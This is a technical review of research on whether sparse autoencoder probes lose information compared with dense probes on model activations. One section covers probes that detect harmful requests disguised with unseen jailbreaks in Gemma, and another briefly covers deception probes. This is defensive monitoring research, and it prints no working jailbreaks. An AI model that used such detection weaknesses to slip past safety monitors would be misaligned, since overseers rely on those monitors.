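Kantamneni and colleagues repeated these experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, using a TopK SAE with about 128,000 latents and an L0 of 55. SAE probes did not improve results on average there either, although they clearly helped on a few datasets.

The results are good evidence against using SAE probes to improve accuracy, but weaker evidence that SAEs discard information. No SAE probe in these comparisons used more than 128 latents. When the team varied k from 1 to 512 for one SAE, AUC rose with k on almost all the datasets. Some of the information missing from the smaller sets of latents must therefore have been present in other latents. A probe trained on all the latents, with enough data, would better test whether the SAE discards information.

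### "Living room" in French

SAE probes also usually did worse than dense probes under distribution shift. For each of eight tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one SAE probe and a logistic regression on the dense activations using the original data, then tested both on 300 shifted examples. For three tasks, they translated the test prompts into other languages. For another three, about historical figures, they changed how names were written or substituted cartoon characters. For the last two, on grammar and on logical relations between sentences, they used harder test examples from an existing collection.

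The team considered two reasons why the SAE probes did worse on shifted data. The probes might rely on latents that track accidental features of the training data, or on relevant latents that stop responding when the data change. To test the first, the team took the top eight latents for three of the worst tasks, had one language model describe them and another rank the descriptions by relevance, and then removed the least relevant latents. Cutting from eight latents to one raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but did not help on the third, which seems to need all eight. The gains were small compared with what the probes had lost under the shift, so accidental features were not the main problem.

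One of the tasks supports the second reason. The probe has to tell whether a text contains the phrase "living room", and one latent does this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. When the team translated the test prompts into French, the latent's AUC fell to 0.64. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The latent was most active on the English phrase and not active at all on the French one. The automatic description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors", is too broad, because the latent responds mainly to the English words.

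Even the score of 0.64 may overstate what the latent detects in French. A latent whose description is about laboratory equipment scored 0.65 on the same test, so the French prompts with and without the phrase may differ in some accidental way.

But the code may still contain the information. As with the separate latent for "short", a French sentence about a living room may activate a latent that was never active in the probe's training data. Training a new probe on the codes of French sentences would show whether they contain the information.

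The dense probe may have had an easier task. If the model represents living rooms in English and French partly along the same direction, a weight learned from English examples also works in French. If the autoencoder splits that direction into separate latents for each language, a probe trained only on English examples works less well in French, even if the latents together lose no information.

This problem should affect a reconstruction probe less, because the decoder adds back the shared part of the direction. If the probe still does badly under a shift, that is stronger evidence that the autoencoder discarded information.

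### Harmful requests with unfamiliar jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran such a test, aiming to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They counted a request as harmful if the user was asking for something harmful, whether or not the model would have refused.

They took their harmful training requests from HarmBench, a safety-testing dataset, and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To some of the harmful requests they added jailbreaks, text meant to stop a model from refusing. They also made harmless requests that look harmful, such as ones asking how many words a harmful text contains. Before training the probes, they used SAE latents to find some accidental formatting differences between the two datasets, then removed them. Removing these differences also helped the dense probes.

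For the shifted test, they changed both the datasets and the disguises. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, and the harmless ones included prompts that models often refuse by mistake. Training used four jailbreaks, and the shifted test used two others. It also used new harmless disguises, such as a request to repeat the text in capital letters. There were 4,046 training examples and 3,850 shifted test examples.

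The team expected the dense probe to do well on familiar data, but thought a probe on a few latents might do better on the shifted data because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the shifted data, which left almost no room for improvement.

The failure of single-latent probes, even on the training data, is understandable for a broad category such as harmful intent. Suppose a latent is active on a share p of the harmful requests and never on a harmless one. A random harmful request then scores above a random harmless one with probability p, and otherwise the two tie at zero. Since ties count as half, the AUC is

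p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2.

A latent that activates on half of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones has an AUC of only 0.75. To reach 0.99, it would have to activate on 98% of the harmful requests. A latent for weapons or fraud could therefore detect its own subject perfectly and still be a poor detector of harm in general.

Smith and colleagues then tried between 2 and 50 latents. With five or more, the probes came close to the dense probe, and with about twenty they fitted the training data and did nearly perfectly on new examples of the same kind. They transferred distinctly less well to the shifted data, the opposite of what the team had predicted for good SAEs. Choosing the latents by the difference in average values or by a penalised regression made little difference.

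One possible reason was that the Gemma Scope SAEs had never been trained on the chat model's conversations. Smith and colleagues therefore trained new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuned the existing ones on it. Both methods helped about equally. They estimate that fine-tuning closed about half the gap between the sparse probes and the dense probe. Adding the probes' training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

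They also trained probes on the reconstruction x̂, which avoids the restriction to a few latents. The table shows how much AUC these probes lost compared with a probe on x.

| SAE | Training data | Ordinary test data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On the shifted data, the dense probe's AUC of 0.999 means it ranks a harmful request below a harmless one in about 1 of every 1,000 pairs. A loss of 0.048 raises this to about 1 in 20. On ordinary test data, the loss adds about 2 misranked pairs per 1,000. Fine-tuning reduced the loss on shifted data by about a fifth but slightly increased the loss on ordinary data.

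### Did the reconstruction lose the information?

The drop in probe performance under distribution shift is some of the best evidence for the sceptics, since it does not depend on choosing a short list of latents. But it could also occur without any loss of information, because the team trained a new probe on the reconstructions, and an SAE can change which patterns such a probe relies on.

A toy case shows how. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the activation have two entries. The first, 2y, is the true signal. The second, y, is an accident of the training data, such as a difference in formatting. Of all the linear probes that separate the classes by a given margin, the one with the smallest weights has weights proportional to 2 and 1. Its score is therefore proportional to

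2(2y) + 1(y) = 5y.

If the accidental entry reverses its sign in new data, the score becomes 4y − y = 3y, which still has the right sign.

Suppose the SAE shrinks the true signal to 0.8y and leaves the accidental one unchanged. A new probe trained on the reconstructions has weights proportional to 0.8 and 1. It classifies every training example correctly, with a score of 1.64y. In the new data its score is 0.64y − y = −0.36y, so it gets every example wrong. The reconstruction still contains all the information about the label, since a probe on its first entry alone would make no mistakes. The new probe fails because the SAE has made the true signal weaker than the accidental one.

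To distinguish the two possibilities, one could train a probe on reconstructions of some shifted prompts and test it on others. If the probe scores close to 0.999, the information survived in x̂, and the original probe failed because it relied on the wrong patterns. If the score stays near 0.95, the SAE removed something that linear probes need.

Smith and colleagues offer four explanations for the failure of the sparse probes, and only one directly implies lost information. One of the other three is that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many latents to represent it but would lose nothing. This explanation cannot account for the losses in the table, because a perfect SAE's reconstruction would equal the activation.

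A second possibility is that harmful intent is a simple combination of concepts, but the SAE has not learned those concepts cleanly. The information might then be spread over too many latents for a sparse probe to recover it. This is a separate question from whether any of the information is missing altogether.

The explanation that does imply a loss is that the dictionary lacks some of the relevant directions, so a probe has to approximate them with those available. This explanation fits the reconstruction results most directly and also fits the improvement from fine-tuning on chat data.

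Finally, the SAE may represent accidental patterns as well as it represents the true signal. Limiting a probe to a few latents then doesn't make it more likely to use the true signal, so it can fail on new data even if the code is complete. The toy case above is a version of this problem.

The team suspects a mixture of causes. If latents are unclean or directions are missing, better training could help. If no short list of latents can capture the concept, that might be a basic limitation of SAEs. It might also be because "harmful intent" is vague and depends on the labeller's judgement, although the dense probe's success on new data makes this less likely. Smith and colleagues also became less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a dense probe under distribution shift. Because of these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority but kept SAEs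 as one of its tools.

### Neutrinos and the limits of single latents

Researchers studying a particle physics model also tested full-code probes, so their results show more clearly where the information goes. The model estimates the direction from which each particle came, using flashes of light recorded by IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. Its activation for each event has 256 entries. The SAE turns these into 1,024 latents, of which about 16 are active on average, and explains 99.4% of the variance.

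In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, the dense linear probe separates the quarter of events with the largest errors in direction from the quarter with the smallest, with an AUC of 0.925. A classifier that uses five simple quantities, such as the total amount of light, reaches 0.787. No single latent passed validation. To pass, a latent had to reach an AUC of at least 0.75 and keep working when the researchers compared only events with similar brightness and similar numbers of flashes. The comparison is uneven because the dense probe did not have to meet the second condition.

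Their best latent for bright, clean events shows why a single latent makes a poor general predictor. It is active on only about 14% of events and is zero on the rest, so it cannot rank them. It still carries information about the error. When the researchers set it to zero, a small network trained to predict the error from the activation predicted higher error.

They compared the dense activation, the full code and single latents more directly on several properties describing the shape of an event. The table gives R² scores for four of these. The last column is the number of latents a k-sparse probe needed to reach 90% of the full-code probe's score.

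| Property | Dense probe | Full-code probe | Best single latent | Latents needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| duration | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 32 |
| straightness | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 128 |
| vertical spread | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 256 |
| concentration of light | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 256 |

For the first three properties, the full code does as well as the activation. Single latents fail only because the information is spread over many of them, so testing them alone would greatly overestimate how much information is lost.

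For the last property, however, the full-code probe scored 0.09 lower than the dense probe, a 15% drop. The SAE for an earlier layer showed a similar drop, from 0.73 to 0.64. A shortage of training data is probably not the cause, because the researchers had almost 70,000 events to fit about a thousand weights. The probe also had access to all the latents, so a restriction to a few of them cannot be responsible. This is stronger evidence that an SAE can discard information useful to a linear probe than any comparison with a short list of latents. The drop also occurred in an SAE that explained more than 99% of the variance.

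### Other changes of data

Studies of other distribution shifts mostly favour dense probes, but not uniformly. One of the larger gaps is in detecting malicious prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that, on datasets left out of training, classifiers on raw activations had an AUC of 0.912 and classifiers on SAE latents had 0.838. When training and test examples came from the same jailbreak dataset, classifiers on latents scored about as well as in Gallifant's favourable study, so testing only that way would have hidden much of the weakness.

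*When Benchmarks Lie* also cites the 113-task study as showing that SAE probes underperform in 98% of settings. That figure seems to come from the much smaller pooling experiment, where last-token SAE probes rarely scored best, though many scores were nearly equal.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of latents may matter more than the SAE itself. The team trained probes to detect whether a passage answers a question, using 2,000 examples from the SQuAD dataset. Single latents from a Gemma 2 chat model reached an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with 0.9 for dense probes. The team then tested the same probes on other kinds of unanswerable question.

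The results varied by dataset. Both kinds of probe did well on equations with missing values. A few latents matched the dense probe on short SQuAD-style questions. They did badly on yes-or-no questions. The dense probe did badly on questions about celebrities, while a few latents did considerably better. Combining several latents raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not improve on the best single latent elsewhere.

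Heindrich and colleagues also found good latents for the yes-or-no, equation and celebrity questions at an earlier layer, but a search on SQuAD had picked different ones. The SAE had represented the distinction in each case, but the right latent was hard to find from one dataset alone. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) suggests that SAE probes also have trouble with new combinations of familiar concepts.

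The differences are also small for deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares activations and SAE latents at one layer of Gemma 2 27B, across several types of lie. The dense probes were slightly stronger overall, but the latents improved some scores where signs of deception overlapped with other safety-related signals.

Other results favour SAEs, including Goodfire's for Rakuten and Anthropic's on translated prompts. In image recognition, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that classifiers on SAE latents did better on distribution-shifted images than baselines using the original embeddings. The SAEs had been trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, before the classifiers were fitted, and the researchers speculate that this made the classes easier to predict. If so, an SAE's training data may affect whether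 it makes a classifier more or less robust.

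## The view that the loss comes from today's dictionaries

The neutrino model's SAE made the concentration of light harder to predict, but that result comes from only one trained SAE. A different sparse code of the same activations might have kept the missing information. Some researchers therefore accept that SAEs lose information but attribute the loss to current training methods.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues argue that a probe on an ideal sparse code could even beat a probe on the dense activations. When a model packs more concepts than dimensions into its activations, a boundary that is straight in the space of concepts can become curved in the space of activations, and a linear probe can't represent a curved boundary.

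### Three concepts in two dimensions

Take a model with three concepts and activations of only two entries. Let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be the strengths of the concepts, each between 0 and 1, with at most two above zero at a time. The activation is

x = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + c₃a₃,

with directions a₁ = (2, 0), a₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and a₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2). The label is 1 when c₁ is above 1/2. Barin-Pacela and colleagues work out this case for a range of angles, and directions 120 degrees apart keep the numbers simple.

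Suppose the training data contain the first concept together with the second, and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. One linear probe classifies all of these examples correctly. Its score is

2c₁ − c₃,

and it predicts a 1 when the score is above 1. In training, c₃ is zero whenever the first concept is present, so the score is just 2c₁. If the first and third concepts then turn up together, c₃ pulls the score down, and c₁ has to exceed (1 + c₃)/2 instead of 1/2. With both strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe misses half of the positives and its accuracy drops to 75%.

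No other linear probe would get everything right, because the correct boundary has a corner. The boundary runs parallel to a₂ where the first two concepts are present, and parallel to a₃ where the first and third are present.

Yet the activation still determines all three strengths. The directions divide the plane into three sectors, and the sector containing x shows which two concepts are present. Solving two equations in two unknowns then gives their strengths. A probe on the recovered strengths needs only c₁, so it works on the new combination too. A nonlinear dense probe could also learn the corner, but only from examples where the first and third concepts occur together.

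### What compressed sensing promises

Compressed sensing is the mathematics of recovering a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries. Here the sparse vector c holds the strengths of m concepts, and the measurements are the d entries of the activation x = Wc, where each column of W is a concept's direction. When there are more concepts than dimensions, infinitely many vectors c produce the same x. But if W never maps two different sparse vectors to the same activation, only one of those vectors is sparse. A standard way to find it is to choose the vector whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values.

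If s concepts are active at once and the directions are suitably random, this works once d is of the order of s ln(m/s). Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if linear probes must be able to read off every concept, d has to grow at least as fast as (s²/ln s) ln(m/s), and that a d of the order of s² ln m is enough. Linear probes can therefore still read many more concepts than there are dimensions, but d must grow roughly with the square of the number active at once, instead of roughly in proportion to it.

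Barin-Pacela and colleagues give an example with a million concepts, of which 100 are active:

- nonlinear recovery: 100 × ln(10,000) ≈ 920 dimensions
- linear recovery: (100²/ln 100) × ln(10,000) = 20,000 dimensions

An activation with 4,096 entries falls between the two. On these figures, it determines which concepts are active, but linear probes can't recover all of them.

These figures are rough because the theorems give only growth rates, and the example sets the unknown constants to 1. In the team's simulations, the constant for nonlinear recovery was about 2, which would raise 920 to about 1,840, still well below 4,096.

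The figure of 20,000 is less certain, because the theorem does not strictly cover a million concepts with 100 active. The proof of the lower bound applies only when the permitted error is larger than s^(3/2)√5/√m, which is 2.24 in this example. Garg and colleagues measure concept strengths on a scale from −1 to 1, so even a probe that always answered zero would stay within that error, since it would never be wrong by more than 1.

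More importantly for anyone training a probe, the bound also concerns the worst case, because it requires every concept to be readable in every possible combination. Two random directions of length 1 in d dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√d, or 1/64 when d is 4,096. If 100 active concepts all shift a probe's score the same way, the total shift is about 100/64, or 1.6, which is enough to outweigh a concept of strength 1. In a typical combination the shifts mostly cancel, leaving a total closer to √100/64, or 0.16, so a linear probe for one concept would usually be right. This may partly explain why dense probes do so well on ordinary test data, even if the activations contain far more concepts than dimensions.

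An ideal code should therefore help most when the interference doesn't cancel. One such case is a compositional shift, which is Barin-Pacela and colleagues' term for a change in the combinations of concepts that occur together. The toy example has this kind of shift, and the interference doesn't cancel because the third concept always moves the score in the same direction.

### One fixed encoder or a new calculation each time

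An SAE's encoder computes a sparse code in a single pass, using fixed weights learned in training, instead of searching for the best code for each activation. Researchers call this amortised inference because the encoder is trained once and then reused for all later activations. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's code and the best sparse code for the same activation. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

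The usual encoder is too simple to recover every sparse vector with two or more active concepts, even when compressed sensing guarantees that recovery is possible. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved this for encoders made of one linear map and a simple nonlinearity in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*.

The example with three concepts shows the difficulty. Writing x₁ and x₂ for the two entries of the activation, the strength of the first concept is

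c₁ = max(0, (x₁ + x₂/√3)/2, (x₁ − x₂/√3)/2).

Computing this requires choosing between two weighted sums of x₁ and x₂. A latent in a ReLU SAE has only one weighted sum, so it must be wrong for some activations. Garg and colleagues reach the related conclusion that adding an offset and an activation function to linear probes does not let a layer store many more readable concepts. An encoder of this kind therefore has much the same limit as a set of dense probes.

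The alternative is to solve for the code of each activation separately. FISTA, short for fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, does this for a given dictionary D. Leaving out the offset, it looks for the code z that minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

These are essentially the two terms of the SAE loss, but now D is fixed and z is the only unknown. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with every latent at zero.
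2. Compute the part of the activation that the current code fails to reconstruct, x − Dz.
3. Add ηDᵀ(x − Dz) to the code, where η is a step size. This raises latents whose directions match the missing part and lowers latents whose directions oppose it.
4. Move every latent towards zero by ηλ, and set it to exactly zero if it would cross.
5. Return to step 2, starting from a point slightly beyond the new code in the direction it has just moved. This momentum speeds up the search.

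A typical run takes 100 to 300 rounds. The first round starts from zero, so it is a linear map and a threshold, like an SAE encoder. The later rounds correct the errors left by the first.

Suppose two latents have unit-length directions with a dot product of 0.5, and the activation is exactly the first direction. With λ = 0.1 and η = 2/3, the latents have values of 0.60 and 0.27 after the first round. The second latent is active only because its direction overlaps with the first. Even without momentum, its value then falls to 0.16, 0.08, 0.03 and finally 0, while the first latent rises to 0.87 and eventually to 0.9, because the penalty keeps it below 1. A fixed encoder could suppress the second latent by raising its threshold, but it would then miss the second concept when that concept was present at low strength.

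FISTA needs a dictionary. Classical dictionary learning finds one by repeatedly solving for the codes with the dictionary fixed, then adjusting the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error with the codes fixed. Barin-Pacela and colleagues call the combination DL-FISTA.

### Is the encoder at fault, or the dictionary?

If an SAE produces a bad code, its encoder may have activated the wrong latents from a good dictionary, or the dictionary may contain the wrong directions. A better encoder can fix only the first problem.

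O'Neill and colleagues tested both parts on synthetic data with 16 concepts, three of them active at a time, in eight dimensions. Given the true dictionary, solving for each input's code produced better codes than either a standard encoder or an encoder with a hidden layer. But when the methods had to learn the dictionary, solving for each input's code with the SAE's dictionary did about as well as using the SAE's encoder. Sparse coding, which learned its own dictionary, scored over 10% higher than both.

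Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran similar comparisons with up to 10,000 concepts and added a compositional shift. The label was whether the first concept's strength exceeded 0.5. In training, that concept occurred only with concepts from one half of the list, and in the shifted test only with concepts from the other half. They matched each true concept with a latent and averaged the correlations across pairs, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery. They also trained the same kind of logistic regression on each method's codes to predict the label.

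The table gives the typical correlations with ten concepts active. The ranges are for the smaller problems.

| Dictionary | Method for computing the code | Correlation with true concepts |
|---|---|---|
| true dictionary | FISTA | 0.95 or more |
| SAE's dictionary | SAE's encoder | 0.15–0.4 |
| SAE's dictionary | FISTA | 0.15–0.4 |
| learned by DL-FISTA | FISTA | 0.75–0.95 |

With the true dictionary, a probe on the codes was also about 97% accurate on new combinations, whatever the number of concepts, so superposition alone doesn't explain the SAEs' failure. The team attributes the failure to the dictionary because replacing the encoder with FISTA made little difference. Tuning the penalty helped some SAEs slightly, raising the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 at 5,000 concepts, but they still did much worse than the true dictionary.

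The diagnosis fits TopK SAEs less well. With 100 concepts, the directions in the TopK dictionary had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, where 1 means the same direction. FISTA on this dictionary reached a correlation of about 0.87, but only about half of the latents the TopK encoder selected were correct. Here the dictionary was good and the encoder was the larger problem. More generally, a bad dictionary can hide a bad encoder, because even perfect inference gives poor results when the directions are wrong.

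Making the encoder more powerful doesn't solve the problem of new combinations either. Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to an SAE for data with three concepts. The SAE recovered the combinations in its training data almost perfectly, but it mapped examples of the new combination onto them.

When dictionary learning worked, probes on the codes were more accurate than probes on the activations. With up to 500 concepts, a probe on DL-FISTA codes was 92% accurate on new combinations, compared with 83% for a probe on the dense activations. Ordinary SAE codes gave no consistent advantage at any size.

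DL-FISTA also failed with thousands of concepts, and fell behind the dense probe. At 5,000 concepts, neither DL-FISTA nor the SAEs found the right directions, with average cosine similarities of only about 0.2 to 0.35. The TopK SAE activated about ten latents, which was the correct number, but only 3% of them were right.

A shortage of data may explain part of this. These tests used 5,000 training examples with ten active concepts each, so with 5,000 concepts, each concept appeared only about ten times. The team varied the amount of data only for 100 concepts. In that test, DL-FISTA's correlation rose from about 0.5 with 100 examples to 0.98 with 1,000, while the SAEs' stayed below 0.5 even with 100,000. More data might also improve DL-FISTA's results at larger numbers of concepts, but there is less reason to expect it to help the SAEs.

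### Tests on Pythia and Gemma

Researchers can't measure how well a code recovers the true concepts in a language model, because nobody knows what those concepts are, but they can compare how well the codes predict labels. Barin-Pacela and colleagues made this comparison on eight text-classification datasets from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. The datasets cover professions in biographies, product reviews, programming languages, news topics and the languages of parliamentary speeches.

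They used activations from Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and Gemma-2-2B. The dictionaries had 2,048 latents for Pythia and 16,384 for Gemma. The table gives the average test accuracy over the eight datasets and three training runs.

| Model | Dense probe | SAE codes | DL-FISTA codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

DL-FISTA is the only method that beats the dense probe on average, by 0.17 percentage points on each model. On Gemma, it beat the dense probe on six of the eight datasets and beat the SAE on all eight by 0.31 to 2.24 points. The team concludes that SAE codes never exceed the dense probe. This is true of the averages, but on one dataset, news topics, the SAE was slightly ahead, at 94.62% against 94.55%.

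These results support the view that better dictionaries can remove the loss. On Gemma, the SAE trailed the dense probe by a full point, and a different way of learning the dictionary and computing the codes more than made up the difference. The results give much weaker support to the claim that sparse codes can do better than activations. On Pythia, with 1,000 test examples per dataset, a gain of 0.17 points means about 14 more correct answers out of 8,000, and the dense probe's accuracy varied by about as much between runs.

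The Pythia dictionaries were also trained on only 50,000 tokens, so the experiment is weak evidence about well-trained SAEs. The team compared the codes only with a linear dense probe, but a nonlinear one would have been a useful comparison because the argument is about nonlinear decision boundaries.

More importantly, neither experiment tests the argument about new combinations, because the training and test texts came from the same datasets. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds particular combinations of concepts in natural text, and they leave building one to future work. The large advantage under a compositional shift has so far appeared only in synthetic data, where the concepts combine linearly and the number active at once is known.

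Scaling DL-FISTA is also a practical obstacle. In the synthetic tests, with up to 1,000 latents, it took about as long as an SAE, but with more latents it took much longer. Its dictionaries also got worse as the number of concepts rose. The team used 16,384 latents on Gemma, while some SAEs for the larger Gemma-2-9B have a million.

Computing codes in a more elaborate way need not make the latents harder to interpret. O'Neill and colleagues trained three kinds of dictionary on GPT-2 and had a language model describe 500 latents from each, then predict from the descriptions where the latents would be active. The median F1 score was around 0.6 for both a standard SAE and a method that optimizes the code separately for each input, and 0.83 for an SAE whose encoder had a hidden layer. They did not test whether any of these codes predicted labels better.

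### Training on a single domain

A less radical fix is to keep the usual SAE and change its training data. A general-purpose SAE has to reconstruct every kind of text with a fixed number of latents, so it may use most of them for common patterns and leave few for specialist concepts. Training on one domain should free latents for that domain's concepts.

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 activations from two Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers. On medical text, these SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs at every L0. A linear map from the activations also predicted their reconstruction error less accurately, which suggests that they missed fewer simple directions.

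The latents also became more specialised. One was active on text about infectious mononucleosis and another on text about taste, whereas the examples from Gemma Scope included latents for "often" and for "a" and "an". But the team trained and judged the latents on the same dataset, so the advantage might be smaller on new medical text.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby did not train probes to predict labels, so their results can't show whether probes on medical SAE features come any closer to matching a dense probe. Better reconstruction makes a smaller gap plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

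The closest evidence that includes a dense probe is mixed. The nanobody SAE matched the dense activations, but on a model already fine-tuned for the task. Fine-tuning SAEs on chat data narrowed the gap on unfamiliar jailbreaks but did not close it.

### Scoring by direction instead of length

A different repair changes what the encoder measures. In an ordinary SAE, each latent starts from the dot product of its encoder weights wᵢ with the activation, which is

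wᵢ·x = ‖wᵢ‖ ‖x‖ cos(wᵢ, x).

The cosine measures how well the directions match, but the score also grows with the length of the activation, ‖x‖. Many language models rescale their activations to a standard length before using them, so this length has little effect on what the model computes next. But if an SAE keeps only the highest-scoring latents across a batch of tokens, tokens with long activations can take up most of the places, even when the latents match them poorly.

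Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, replaced the score with

eᵇ‖x‖ᵃ cos(wᵢ, x),

plus an offset for each latent. With a = 0 only direction counts, and with a = 1 the length counts as much as it does in an ordinary SAE. Training chooses a and b. When all latents shared one exponent, a settled at about 0.26, and when each latent had its own, the average was about 0.08.

They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on activations from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, over 500 million tokens. The ordinary and cosine-scored SAEs each explained about 77% of the variance. But the average accuracy of the best single latent on eight SAEBench datasets rose from 0.667 to 0.808 with a shared exponent and to 0.813 with separate exponents.

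Naihin and Stambler argue that the ordinary SAE wasted most of its dictionary. About 56,000 of its 64,000 working latents had no counterpart in the cosine-scored SAE, and 86% of those latents' activations occurred on the quarter of tokens with the longest activation vectors. When the probes could use only latents that both SAEs learned, the cosine-scored SAE's lead shrank from about 15 points to 2.

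Another of their experiments complicates this explanation. They swapped the scoring rule in trained SAEs without changing any weights, and probing accuracy depended on which rule they used. If the ordinary SAE had never learned the useful directions, changing the rule alone should not have recovered them. So some of the loss seems to come from how the encoder selects latents, as it did for the TopK SAE in the synthetic tests.

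The improvement is large, but it is over another SAE, and the main comparison does not include a dense probe. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained a dense probe on Gemma-2-2B that reached 95.6% on SAEBench's text-classification datasets. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but a single latent at 81% is probably still well short of what a dense probe on Qwen could reach.

Naihin and Stambler also found that the lead fell from 14.6 points with one latent to 9.4 with five. The ordinary SAE therefore kept some of the seemingly missing information but spread it over several latents. Since the two SAEs reconstruct activations equally well, their full codes might differ much less, but testing this would require a probe on the full codes.

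The benefit also varies by model and task. It was only 3.4 points on Gemma-2-2B. For Qwen, the ordinary SAE did 3.5 points better than the cosine-scored one on sentiment, perhaps because activation length helps predict sentiment. The advantage disappeared in the deep layers of three models that use another kind of normalisation.

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, also improved on ordinary SAEs without reconstructing more. A linear map can predict much of a later layer's activation from an earlier layer's, so they subtracted this prediction and trained the SAE on the remainder. With a set of such SAEs on Gemma-2-9B, probe accuracy rose from 78.6% to 84.0% with one latent and from 86.5% to 90.1% with five. They too compared their method only with ordinary SAEs. A fair comparison with dense activations would need to include those from all the layers whose latents the probe could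 use.

On the smaller Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs were better for probing than ordinary ones, even though they explained less of the variance at every sparsity level.

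## The view that prediction is the wrong test

People trying to build better dictionaries still treat probe accuracy as the measure to improve. Some researchers question that standard because a dictionary might be useful for other things, and even a perfect one might not produce better probes than the dense activations.

### Would perfect latents make better probes?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to how Smith and colleagues interpreted their negative results on harmful requests. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations down completely into latents that people can understand, sparse probes on those latents might not generalise much better than dense probes. In his view, the experiments really tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If they don't, that is a limit of interpretability in general,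 and better SAEs would not remove it. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise write that even a model's "true" features might help probes only slightly.

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote both studies, answered that probing was only one of several reasons for losing confidence in SAEs. Other practical uses had failed, such as making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Researchers kept finding faults like absorption, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived, or were cases of discovery. But Nanda also thought the probing result counted against SAEs. He would have accepted SAE probes that came close to the dense probe, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAE had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the SAE was bad.

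Marks and Nanda are partly discussing different comparisons. Marks explains why sparse probes might fail to beat dense ones, while Nanda worries that they do worse. Marks's argument is strongest against the results for short lists of latents, but it does not explain why probes on the full reconstructions also did worse on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

Another reader of the same post as Marks raised a different problem, which is that the labels come from a benchmark and the model may have its own, slightly different notion of harm. An SAE that captured the model's notion would do worse on the benchmark but be more useful for understanding the model. The reader suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request.

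Marks would accept a test in which people read the latents' descriptions and decide which ones a probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar, pruning latents by their descriptions, but on only three tasks and with mixed results.

### Known and unknown concepts

In *Position*, Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues distinguish acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones. In probing, the researcher chooses the concept in advance, for example whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Steering, changing a model's activations so that its output shows some property, also starts from a chosen concept. In discovery, the researcher is trying to find the concept. For example, a researcher might have thousands of headlines with their click rates and want to know what the popular ones have in common. The answer could be a familiar concept such as surprise, which counts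 as unknown only because the researcher could not have named it beforehand.

Peng and colleagues point out that the best-known negative results all involve known concepts. Besides the 113 probing tasks, they cite a study of 500 concepts in which logistic regression and asking a language model both detected concepts better than SAE latents did. In the same study, prompting and fine-tuning steered models better than SAEs did. Goodfire's filter for personal information is one exception to this pattern, and Peng and colleagues do not rule out others.

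They also explain why an unreliable latent does less harm in discovery. A latent that misses a fifth of the relevant texts is a poor detector, but it can still suggest the right concept. Once researchers have described the concept, they can label the texts for it directly and test the relationship without using the SAE again.

The same approach can suggest how a model works. Anthropic researchers used a close relative of SAEs to study a model writing a couplet that rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and further experiments supported this. Those experiments were necessary because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues stress, a latent can be a useful predictor without being part of the model's computation. This distinction doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what predicts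 clicks.

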